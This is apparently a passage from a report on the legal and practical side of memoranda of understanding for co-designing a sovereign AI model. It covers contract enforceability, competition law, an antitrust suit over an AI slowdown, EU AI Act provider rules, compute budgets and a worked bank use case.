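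Unlike Lord Ackner, Leval favoured enforcing such commitments, and his argument was practical. Without them, he reasoned, borrowers and lenders would have to pay for pages of detailed drafting before they knew whether they had a deal. This argument is stronger for loans, where most of the missing clauses are conventional, than for a model that nobody has built. Leval also recognised a strong presumption against binding force where a document has open terms, requires later approvals and is meant to be followed by a further contract. Most design-stage memoranda would have all these features, and would lack the agreed main terms that a Type II agreement needs.

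A company that breaks a promise to negotiate in good faith can owe large damages. SIGA Technologies owned a smallpox drug of uncertain value and was running out of money. PharmAthene lent it money and agreed to merge with it. The companies also agreed that if the merger fell through, they would negotiate a licence for the drug in good faith, following an attached term sheet. The drug's prospective value then rose to more than $3 billion. SIGA ended the merger agreement when a deadline passed, then demanded licence terms drastically different from those in the term sheet.

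The term sheet's footer read "Non-binding terms", but this didn't help SIGA because the promise to negotiate was in the loan and merger agreements, which were binding. In May 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court held that PharmAthene could claim expectation damages, the profit it would have made from the licence. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2013), such damages are available only if a court is reasonably certain that the parties would have reached an agreement without the defendant's bad faith. The trial judge had first awarded a smaller sum under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who rely on a promise without having a contract. According to Justia's *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc*, the Supreme Court rejected that basis for damages because PharmAthene had an enforceable contract.

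On reconsideration the lower court awarded $113 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in December 2015. PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made a profit, but not the amount. Richter, Simmons and Weinstein (2016) note in *Negotiation in Good Faith* that courts in New York, California and elsewhere have usually awarded only reliance damages, which repay money already spent. They also see reasons Delaware judges might confine the ruling to similar facts. By the time SIGA broke its promise, the drug had study results, grants and orders. A model in its design phase has no comparable record, so a developer or a bank would struggle to prove that it would have profited from a contract.

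### Germany and France

German and French law impose duties on negotiators who have promised nothing. Under the German Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations*, obligations arise when contract negotiations start, and each side must respect the other's rights and interests. Neither side has to keep negotiating, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pre contractual negotiations*, but a party that leads the other to expect a contract soon and then leaves without good cause may have to reimburse the other's wasted spending. Under a German judgment that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in translation, the party that left is liable only if it made the contract seem certain.

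Baker McKenzie advises that this liability may apply even where the parties have signed a non-binding MoU, for instance when a seller only pretends to be interested. Bad faith is hard to prove, so careful buyers ask for a fee payable if the deal collapses. Some German companies instead agree on who will bear the costs. GvW's *April 2013 Blog* (2013) describes a letter of intent in which one partner in a planned acquisition agreed to repay up to €400,000 of the other's investigation and legal costs if either ended the talks.

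In France, the duty to negotiate in good faith is a matter of public policy. The Civil Code, as translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, leaves people free to start, continue and break off negotiations but makes them liable for fault in how they do so. Squire Patton Boggs' *Breakdown in negotiations in the context of the purchase of a business* explains that French judges consider how long the talks had lasted and how far they had progressed. A company that breaks off after a year, on the eve of signing, is more likely to be held liable than one that leaves after two meetings. The injured party cannot recover the benefits it expected from the contract, or compensation for losing the chance to obtain them.

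French law also makes anyone who misuses or discloses confidential information from negotiations liable, with or without a confidentiality clause. A party that knows something of decisive importance to the other's consent must disclose it if the other is legitimately unaware of it or relies on that party, and the parties cannot exclude this duty. For example, if a French ministry wanted a sovereign model and the developer knew that its model had started from a foreign company's parameters, the developer would probably have to tell the ministry before they signed the contract. English law has no equally general duty to volunteer information, so an English customer should ask and get the answer in writing.

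### The memorandum between Britain and OpenAI

The memorandum DSIT and OpenAI published on 21 July 2025 is a good example of how such texts avoid creating obligations, because it is short enough to read in full.

The memorandum's introduction describes a "shared intent" to establish partnerships. The first section discusses the promise of AI and a common vision of a British AI industry "rooted in democratic values", but it doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

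The second section, on adoption, begins with firmer wording. The two "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models in government and business. In a contract, "will" often marks a duty, but here the duty would be to look for opportunities together, and either side could claim to have done so. The examples that follow are optional. The collaboration "may include" projects across departments in fields such as justice, defence and education technology, and "may also include" skills workshops and public engagement. DSIT doesn't undertake to run any trials or buy any licences.

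Under the third section, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's infrastructure priorities. This may include "exploring" its participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government chose for data centres. OpenAI could meet this commitment by attending a meeting. The section does not specify an amount of money, a site, a number of chips or a date.

The fourth section covers technical information. OpenAI and the government are to work together to understand what the models can do and how they threaten security, and to reduce the risks they find. Reducing risks is at least an outcome, whereas in the other sections they promise only to search. But DSIT and OpenAI don't define the risks or say who must reduce them. They may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and may develop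 a new programme for sharing information. OpenAI doesn't promise access to any particular model, before or after release.

These sections use "may" five times and "explore" or "exploring" four times. An English judge would probably have found them too uncertain to enforce even without the last paragraph, which states explicitly that the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The final phrase preserves separate contracts, so if OpenAI and the AI Security Institute have a confidentiality agreement, for example, the memorandum doesn't weaken it.

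The paragraph ends with an awkward sentence: "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions." DSIT presumably meant that the memorandum neither promises OpenAI a government contract nor counts against it when it bids for one. Any purchase would have to follow public procurement rules separately.

Conduct is unlikely to turn this memorandum into a contract, although it did so for RTS and Müller. Those companies had negotiated a price and dozens of clauses, and lacked only the signatures. The memorandum between DSIT and OpenAI would have no terms to enforce even without its disclaimer. A department that later ordered software at an agreed price would be making a new contract.

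The memorandum also has no clauses on confidentiality, intellectual property, costs, exclusivity or governing law. A political statement of intent may not need them, but a bank that plans to show a developer its money-laundering investigations would need more than this memorandum provides.

### The clauses that usually bind

Commercial parties usually make at least some of the terms on which they work together binding. Müller and RTS did so for costs, governing law and jurisdiction, and Pretoria and Blankney did so for exclusivity.

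| Clause | What the parties usually promise | If an English-law MoU has no such clause |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | To use the other's information only for the project, keep it secret, and return or delete it at the end | The law may still protect information that one side plainly gave in confidence, but the parties can disagree about what that covers |
| Intellectual property | Who owns existing material, and who will own joint results such as test questions or software | Each side generally keeps what it brought; the ownership of joint results is open to dispute |
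| Costs | To bear their own costs, or to repay certain costs if the talks fail | Each side normally bears its own |
| Exclusivity | Not to negotiate with rivals until a fixed date | Each side may talk to anyone |
| Governing law and courts | Which country's law applies and where the parties can sue | A court has to work this out, which is harder when the parties are in different countries |

Drafters have to list any binding clauses as exceptions. If they add a confidentiality clause to a memorandum and then declare the whole document "not legally binding", as DSIT and OpenAI did with theirs, they make it unclear whether the clause they most wanted to enforce is binding.

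Exclusivity calls for more caution in a design-stage MoU than in a company sale because it can last much longer. In a sale, the buyer wants the seller to stop talking to others for a few weeks. A bank that promised to discuss AI with only one developer until the model was ready could be bound for a year or more, while other developers released better models. LSEG has publicly insisted on choosing its suppliers freely, which suggests that it would be reluctant to sign such a clause.

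An otherwise non-binding memorandum can still influence a model, partly because its promise of confidentiality is enforceable. Without that promise, a bank would have only goodwill to rely on, and couldn't safely show a start-up real alerts, its investigators' decisions and the mistakes that regulators have criticised. With it, the bank can share enough for the developer to change the design.

### A bank, a developer and 5,000 alerts

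In a hypothetical example, a bank and a developer sign an MoU under English law in which only the confidentiality and governing-law clauses are binding. The bank hands over records of 5,000 old money-laundering alerts, and two of its investigators spend three months explaining how they decided each case. Their time costs the bank £60,000. The developer spends £150,000 on engineers and computing. In the fourth month it finds a larger customer in another industry and ends the project.

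The bank can't normally recover the £60,000. Under *Walford*, the developer may leave at any time and for any reason, and a promise to continue in good faith would not have changed that. A costs clause would have let the bank recover the money. The bank might also recover its wasted expenses for misrepresentation if the developer had made a false statement, such as saying it had already reserved the computing time when it knew it hadn't.

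Even if the bank had been the one to leave, it would not owe the developer the £150,000, because the developer spent that money in the hope of a sale. The developer would have a much stronger case if the bank had ordered a prototype for £100,000, approved a specification, paid the first invoice and later asked for changes. The two might then have made a contract by conduct, like RTS and Müller, even if they had planned to sign a formal one later.

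Some English legal writers have suggested unjust enrichment as another remedy, under which a party gives back a benefit that it has no right to keep. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Culpa in Contrahendo* points out that this remedy removes the gain of the party that broke off the talks, and that party has often gained nothing. If the developer abandons the banking project completely, it has gained little from the investigators' three months. The claim becomes more plausible if the developer puts the investigators' explanations into a product for other banks.

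The governing law would make a considerable difference to what the bank could recover after the developer left:

| Governing law | Wasted costs | Benefits expected from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| England | No, without a costs clause, a misrepresentation or a contract formed by conduct | No, unless a contract was formed by conduct |
| New York | Possibly, if the developer had bound itself to negotiate in good faith and broke that promise | Rarely |
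| Delaware | Possibly, after a breach of the same kind of promise | Possibly, if the two would have signed but for the developer's bad faith |
| Germany | Possibly, if the developer had made a contract seem certain and left without good cause | Not normally |
| France | Possibly, if the developer was at fault in how it conducted or ended the talks | No |

The bank's claim might fail even in Germany or France. A developer that finds a better customer in the fourth month, before anyone has discussed a price, has done little to make a contract seem certain. A French judge would also consider how early the talks ended.

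The bank's strongest claim concerns the alerts. The developer must keep them secret and stop using them, and the bank can ask a court to order it to do so. The developer doesn't acquire the records by holding a copy. Nor does the bank acquire any part of the model by having supplied them, unless the two agreed that it would. (If the records identify customers, data-protection law applies as well, whatever the MoU provides.)

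The case is harder if the developer has already trained a model on the alerts, because deleting the files doesn't undo the training, and retraining without them may cost more than the whole project was worth. The bank might prove a breach of confidence but still struggle to show how much money it lost. It would do better to agree, before sending any files, that the developer may test the model on the alerts but not train on them. The developer can then keep the alerts on a separate machine and delete them when the project ends.

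## Which laws apply even if the memorandum binds no one?

A "not legally binding" clause affects only what the signatories owe each other. Laws that protect outsiders, such as customers, rival suppliers, taxpayers and shareholders, still apply. Competition law matters most for a project like Lumen Sovereign, because many of its members compete with one another. HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest seek the same current account and mortgage customers, BT and Vodafone sell to the same businesses, and BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo and Thales may bid for the same defence contracts.

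### When an understanding counts as an agreement

The UK Competition Act 1998, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the US Sherman Act all prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and none of them requires a contract. Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), companies have an agreement once they have expressed "a concurrence of wills to cooperate". An older guideline from the rail regulator ORR gives unwritten "gentlemen's agreements" as an example, and *Competing fairly*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, warns that a shared understanding may be enough.

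The Act's prohibition has to cover agreements that no court would enforce, because any agreement it prohibits is void. If only enforceable agreements counted, the prohibition would never apply.

Companies can break the law without agreeing on anything. In a "concerted practice", rivals knowingly cooperate in practice instead of taking the risks of competing, for example by telling each other what they plan to charge and then acting on it. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), one of the EU cases on which the CMA relies, five Dutch mobile operators met and discussed what they paid their dealers. The EU Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice.

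American law is about as broad. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers every "contract, combination... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and US courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Companies that behave alike, each for its own reasons, do not meet that test.

A signed MoU therefore removes most of the doubt about whether the signatories had an agreement. That agreement may not restrict competition, since many agreements between competitors don't. But the CMA can fine a company that gets this wrong up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

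### Rival banks and a shared model

An MoU between a bank and Cosine is what competition lawyers call a vertical agreement, one between a customer and a supplier. Two banks that design a model together have a horizontal agreement, one between competitors, which regulators examine more closely. It is unclear whether Cosine's members signed one document or a dozen, but this matters less in competition law than in contract law. The CMA's short guide *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) explains that the law treats businesses that work together as having an agreement. If staff from Lloyds and NatWest decided in a joint workshop what the model should do, the two banks would have an agreement, whatever each had signed.

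Meeting Cosine separately doesn't remove the risk entirely. Suppose Lloyds planned to launch an AI mortgage service and told Cosine the date, expecting Cosine to tell NatWest, and NatWest then changed its own plans. A regulator could treat all three as parties to one concerted practice, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning that they are harmful enough by nature that the regulator does not have to prove any effect on the market. The CMA's examples include fixing prices, rigging bids, exchanging competitively sensitive information and paying a competitor to delay a product. Section 2 of the Act, as set out in *Part I Competition* (2007), also mentions agreements that limit "technical development" or share "sources of supply". If an agreement does not restrict competition by object, the regulator has to examine its effects.

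Listing use cases and testing a model together is unlikely to restrict competition by object. The CMA accepts that competitors who cooperate can pool know-how, share risks and bring out new products faster. An agreement that does restrict competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions in section 9 of the Act. It must bring clear efficiencies, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies have to judge this themselves, because they don't apply to the CMA for approval.

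For example, three banks might pool old cases to build a tool that catches more money launderers and raises fewer false alarms. Customers would benefit because the banks would freeze fewer accounts by mistake, and each bank would still set its own fees and decide whom to investigate. The banks would struggle to justify a clause forbidding each of them to develop a rival tool, since the shared tool could work without that clause.

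Joint research can also qualify for a block exemption, which makes a category of agreements lawful without individual assessment. Under the British order of 2022, companies that already compete in the relevant market must together hold no more than 25 per cent of it. That market would probably be the one for AI tools, in which the banks sell little or nothing. The order also normally requires all the parties to have full access to the results, both to use them and to do further research. This condition looks harder to meet, because Cosine plans to license its model to customers. If Lumen Sovereign fell outside the order, the members could still rely on section 9 or argue that they had not restricted competition.

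Writing a technical standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can access it on fair terms. Cosine's coalition doesn't appear to be open, but its members are writing requirements for one product, and other developers can ignore them. The risk would grow if the banks agreed with each other to impose the same requirements on every AI supplier, especially if only Cosine could meet them. The CMA's guidance includes a worked example of a standard that competitors cannot meet.

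A promise to avoid other suppliers would be even riskier. Babcock can decide on its own to buy only British AI, but if Babcock, BAE and Thales agreed that none of them would buy from OpenAI, they would be organising a boycott. The CMA lists lower dependence on certain products among the possible benefits of cooperation, but the companies would also have to show that the boycott was indispensable, and each of them could reduce its dependence without one. LSEG's insistence on choosing its suppliers freely therefore makes legal as well as commercial sense.

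In daily work, the hardest part is deciding which information is sensitive. The CMA defines this as information that reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. A good use case needs detail, some of which may reveal a bank's plans.

| What rival members do | Likely treatment in the UK | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how they investigate a money-laundering alert | Rarely a problem | Describe current practice and leave out future plans |
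| Pool old test cases | Usually acceptable as joint research | Remove details of customers, prices and volumes |
| Tell each other their launch dates, fees or planned cost savings | Possibly unlawful by object | Tell only the developer, under a duty not to pass it on |
| Write common security requirements | Usually acceptable if each member can depart from them | Publish them so that other developers can meet them |
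| Agree not to buy from other developers | Probably unlawful | Let each member choose alone |

The treatment under Article 101 would probably be similar. The EU adopted new rules on horizontal agreements in June 2023, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the British guidance as largely aligned with them.

### The American position

American companies currently have less official guidance. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026. The FTC asked for views on data sharing, joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors, all of which could arise in an AI consortium. The agencies were still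 working on the update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *The Prompt* (2026), asked antitrust experts what new guidelines should cover.

In the meantime, companies have to rely on statutes and court decisions. Judges condemn some agreements between rivals outright, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the "rule of reason". Federal law guarantees rule-of-reason review to joint research ventures. If a venture also notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, people who successfully sue it can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that existing routes leave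 AI companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

That debate reached court on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued the rival developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs, who want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The case involves no MoU, but the plaintiffs are asking the court to find that something even less formal amounted to an agreement.

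According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied that day that they agreed. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

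*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started working together some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

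The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money when the main rivals agree to improve more slowly than competition would force them to. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea may each be stating only an opinion, and the reports mention no common speed, date or way of checking. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. US antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests.

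If the court found an agreement to slow down, safety would be a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety against a loss of competition. The California court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these questions yet.

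An exemption from Congress would protect future talks, but it has little support. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

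Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could work within existing law.

The harm alleged in *Buist* doesn't fit Lumen Sovereign, whose members are trying to bring another model to market. But any consortium could produce the kind of evidence used in *Buist*. If rival banks issued a joint press release saying they would stop using American models, a claimant could quote it in court.

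### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", which must, among other things, document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A British developer comes under these rules if it places its model on the EU market. That could easily happen with Lumen Sovereign, because Thales, Leonardo and Telefónica belong to groups based in the EU and some of the other members do business there.

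Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An organisation that only helps with the design is not a provider. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of company B developing a model for company A. If A places the model on the EU market, A is the provider.

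Cosine would therefore normally be the provider of a model it sells as Lumen Sovereign, even if banks chose half the use cases. But if BT commissioned its own version and sold it to European customers under the BT name, BT could be the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. A vague MoU does little to settle this, so members who expect to sell the model in the EU should agree early on who will be responsible.

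A member could also become the model's provider by bringing it to a market the developer had excluded. If Cosine's licence clearly excluded the EU and a member nevertheless built the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission would regard that member as the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. A modifier becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 operations, the threshold above which the Commission considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose. A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its modification.

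Members who fine-tune a model are unlikely to reach a third. All of EngGPT2's post-training, for example, took less than 2 per cent of the model's computing time.

Cosine's position is less clear. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, its 500,000 GPU-hours come to 500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. This is seven times the general threshold, so a model that Cosine trained from scratch would count as general-purpose. If Cosine instead enlarged an existing model that had taken 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the one-third mark would be 10^24, more than its whole allocation, so under this test Cosine might not become a provider at all. If the original had taken 10^24 operations, Cosine could easily pass the mark. Who has to answer to European regulators may thus depend on the base model, which Cosine hasn't disclosed.

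The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, the finished applications that companies build around a model. A bank that built a loan-approval system on Lumen Sovereign could be the provider of that system, while Cosine remained the provider of the model. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption could cover a custom product for Babcock, but not the same model in a bank.

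### Public buyers and public computing time

A public body that helps shape a model may later want to buy it. Under the UK Procurement Act 2023, the body may consult suppliers before it invites bids, but it must take steps to prevent those suppliers from gaining an unfair advantage. If it can't remove a supplier's advantage, it must exclude that supplier from the competition. EU procurement law has similar rules.

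A hospital trust might spend six months explaining its records to one developer and then invite bids for a model exactly like the one that developer had built. Rivals would have good grounds to complain. The trust could lower the risk by publishing the information it gave the developer, describing the task rather than the model, and giving other bidders enough time to prepare. A private bank can buy the model it helped to design without inviting bids.

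Public computing time may count as a subsidy even when no money changes hands. Under the UK Subsidy Control Act 2022, help from public resources is a subsidy if it gives particular businesses an advantage they couldn't get on market terms and could affect competition, investment or trade. At the €2 per GPU-hour that Engineering Group assumed for EngGPT2, Cosine's award would be worth about €1 million, well above the £315,000 that a public authority can give a business over three years with few formalities. For larger amounts, the authority must check that the subsidy serves a public purpose, is proportionate and does not distort competition too much, unless it has already assessed this for a wider scheme. A competitor can challenge the decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

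The members could become indirect beneficiaries if Cosine had to pass the benefit of the free computing on to them through lower prices. In the EU, the equivalent state aid rules often require a government to notify the Commission before granting the aid.

### What listed companies have to announce

A company listed in London must publish inside information as soon as possible, though it may delay if it has a legitimate reason, keeps the information secret and doesn't mislead the public. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. A non-binding memorandum can be inside information, because the rules also cover events that may reasonably be expected to happen.

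Whether a listed company must announce an MoU usually depends on how large the deal is relative to the company. HSBC's shares are unlikely to move because the bank has offered advice to a company with 30 employees, so HSBC probably had no duty to announce anything. A small listed developer that signed an MoU with HSBC might well have to announce it. In the United States, companies must report a "material definitive agreement" within four business days, but this rule covers only enforceable obligations, so an ordinary MoU does not trigger it.

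Companies that announce an MoU must still describe it accurately. If a listed developer presented a promise to discuss use cases as an order from a bank, investors might buy its shares expecting revenue that the bank had not promised. This could be market manipulation in Britain and securities fraud in the United States. Cosine is private, so it has no listed share price that an announcement could inflate, but each listed member is responsible for its own statements to investors.

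## How do members choose a model's use cases?

A bank that joins a project like Lumen Sovereign usually brings a complaint, such as that its investigators spend their days closing false money-laundering alerts. The bank and the developer have to turn the complaint into a task a model can be trained on, weigh it against other members' tasks, find data, choose training methods and set a test. Under an ordinary MoU, the developer makes the final decision on nearly all of this.

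### From a complaint to a training decision

A usable task description covers what the model receives, what it has to produce, which software it may operate, who checks the result and which mistakes matter most. Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI*, a public request for input dated 1 July 2026, asked where current models fall short, which datasets and tests the company should use, and which tools the model would need. Anyone could answer, including people outside the coalition. Cosine didn't explain how it would rank the answers, or whether a signatory's request would count for more than an outsider's.

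| Step | What a member can do | What an ordinary MoU leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task | Write the description, since its staff know the work | Whether to accept the task |
| Rank it | State a preference and explain what the task is worth | The final order and each task's share of the computing time |
| Find data | Decide which of its own records to release | Which data to train on, and in what proportions |
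| Choose training methods | Lend experts to write and grade answers | Everything else |
| Set a test | Write the test and keep the questions secret | Whether a failure delays the launch |

Cosine had done much of the ranking of use cases before it announced the coalition. On the day of the announcement, it published a plan to use about a third of its computing time for software engineering and the rest for wider uses such as security testing, identity and money-laundering checks on customers, and clinical trial coordination. Tech.eu also listed legal document review and healthcare administration, and reported that Cosine already had datasets for more than 30 workflows in regulated industries. Unless Cosine had consulted members privately, they could only propose changes to this list.

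The published training steps also lean more heavily towards code than the one-third figure suggests. In its roadmap, Cosine planned to choose between trial versions of the architecture by their prediction error, software-engineering tests, handling of long documents, stability and performance, but listed no test specific to banking or medicine. The only post-training it described is coding demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cosine may plan to cover the wider uses in continued pre-training, or it may have left post-training for them off a short web page. A bank should ask about this, because a model would learn to complete an investigation during post-training.

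A member can improve its chances by bringing data, because a developer can much more easily accept a request that comes with the data it needs. *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (Stubbs, 2026) reports that the Welsh Government agreed in September to give Cosine data, resources and expertise to improve how Lumen handles Welsh. The Welsh Government isn't on any published list of signatories, and Welsh wasn't among the priorities announced in June.

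Developers can sometimes create the missing data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how a Swiss model was trained to translate German into each of the six varieties of Romansh, a small Swiss language. The developers used software to translate ordinary Romansh texts into German, then trained the model to turn the German back into the original Romansh, using 5,000 examples for each variety. A bank could similarly start from finished investigation reports and have software write the case files that might have led to them, though someone would have to check that the invented files made sense.

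The Apertus team used reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and precisely worded instructions, because the method is easiest where software can check an answer. To improve conversation, the team had another model judge the answers. Cosine (2026) trained its current coding model, Lumen Outpost, with automatic graders that penalised duplicated code and unnecessary comments. A member's experts can tell the developer what a grader should reward, though the member can't realistically choose the algorithm.

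The main danger with a test is that the developer has already used it to develop the model. During the post-training of *Apertus 1.5*, the larger model's average on the tests the team used for development rose by 9 points, from 52.2 to 61.2. Its average on six tests the team never consulted when selecting versions rose by only 3.2 points. The two sets differ in content and difficulty, which may explain part of the gap, but a customer who saw only the development scores would have expected too much. The team also found test questions in its training material. Its software flagged 9,114 examples in one multilingual dataset, and a check of 100 suggested that about 71 per cent were translations of real test questions. A member that keeps its own test questions secret avoids most of this problem.

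### How far 500,000 GPU-hours go

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the supercomputer's exact size as 5,448 chips, and TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports the same number for the finished machine. Cosine's award therefore equals 3.8 days of the whole machine's time. That is generous by academic standards. TechFinitive reports that nearly 60 research projects together used about 100,000 GPU-hours on the machine's first phase between January and early June 2025.

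The award comes to about 7 × 10^23 operations if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. That speed assumes Cosine achieves 40 per cent of the chip's peak of 989 trillion, the usual figure for 16-bit arithmetic.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues quote about four times that peak, but for less precise 8-bit numbers. Cosine could train faster by using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training, if the lower precision didn't harm the model too much.

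The 40 per cent figure is probably optimistic. *Apertus* (2025), on the first version of the Swiss model, reports 6.74 × 10^24 operations in about 6 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, or 32 per cent of the peak. The team's more realistic estimate of 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions, lowers this to 21 per cent. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also averaged about 21 per cent for EngGPT2, which has the same general architecture type as Lumen Sovereign but ran on older chips. At 21 per cent, Cosine would get about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the first estimate.

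The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 700 times Cosine's allocation at 40 per cent, and about 1,300 times at 21 per cent. Developers don't always disclose how much computing they use, so larger runs may exist.

These figures leave out any computing that another developer used to train the starting model. If Cosine started from a model that took as much computing as the first Apertus, Cosine's own training would add only about a tenth more. The finished model could then be far better than one trained with only 7 × 10^23 operations in total.

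Two thirds of the allocation is about 333,000 GPU-hours. If 30 workflows shared this equally, each would get about 11,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to using the whole machine for about two hours. That would be worth about €22,000 at the €2 per GPU-hour assumed for EngGPT2.

The even split only gives a sense of scale. Training doesn't divide neatly, because a model that learns to read contracts also gets better at reading loan agreements. Some of the 30 workflows may involve software and draw on the other third. Cosine also needs computing for trial runs and mistakes, and it hasn't published how much it has reserved for them.

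Even so, 11,000 GPU-hours may be more than a narrow task can use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 49.2 billion active parameters and the 40 per cent assumption, one workflow's share would be enough to train on about 54 billion tokens. If a bank's old case files average 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), 5,000 of them come to 50 million tokens, about a thousandth of that. Reinforcement learning uses far more computing per case because the model attempts each one repeatedly. But for many workflows, good examples and people who can judge the answers will probably be scarcer than computing, and members can supply both.

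### One request, from alert to acceptance test

Take the money-laundering alerts as an example. All the numbers in it are invented.

A bank receives 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month. Its investigators spend 40 minutes on each, close 95 per cent as false alarms and escalate the remaining 500. The bank first asks for a model that "detects money laundering". The developer's engineers spend a day with the investigators and learn that existing software already does this, though badly, and that the investigators spend most of their time collecting transactions and writing up why they closed a case. The bank and the developer therefore agree on a narrower task. The model will read the alert, the customer's file and a year of transactions, then write a one-page summary that cites each transaction it relies on. It will also recommend whether to close or escalate the alert, but an investigator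 will make the decision.

The developer can already tell from this description that the model has to handle long files, cite sources accurately and run on the bank's own servers, but doesn't need to browse the web or contact customers.

The bank estimates that the model would halve the time spent on each alert and save about 3,300 hours a month. Two other banks have asked for nearly the same thing, so the developer sees three possible buyers and ranks the task near the top. The developer gives the task 11,000 GPU-hours, and the banks learn of this afterwards.

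The bank offers 5,000 old alerts on which two investigators agree, and 250 of these should be escalated. Its lawyers allow the developer to test the model on the alerts but not to train on them, so the developer writes 20,000 fictional cases for training, and the bank's investigators correct 500 of them. The developer first trains the model to imitate good summaries, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, software checks whether the cited transactions exist and the totals add up, and a grader model scores the reasoning against the investigators' notes.

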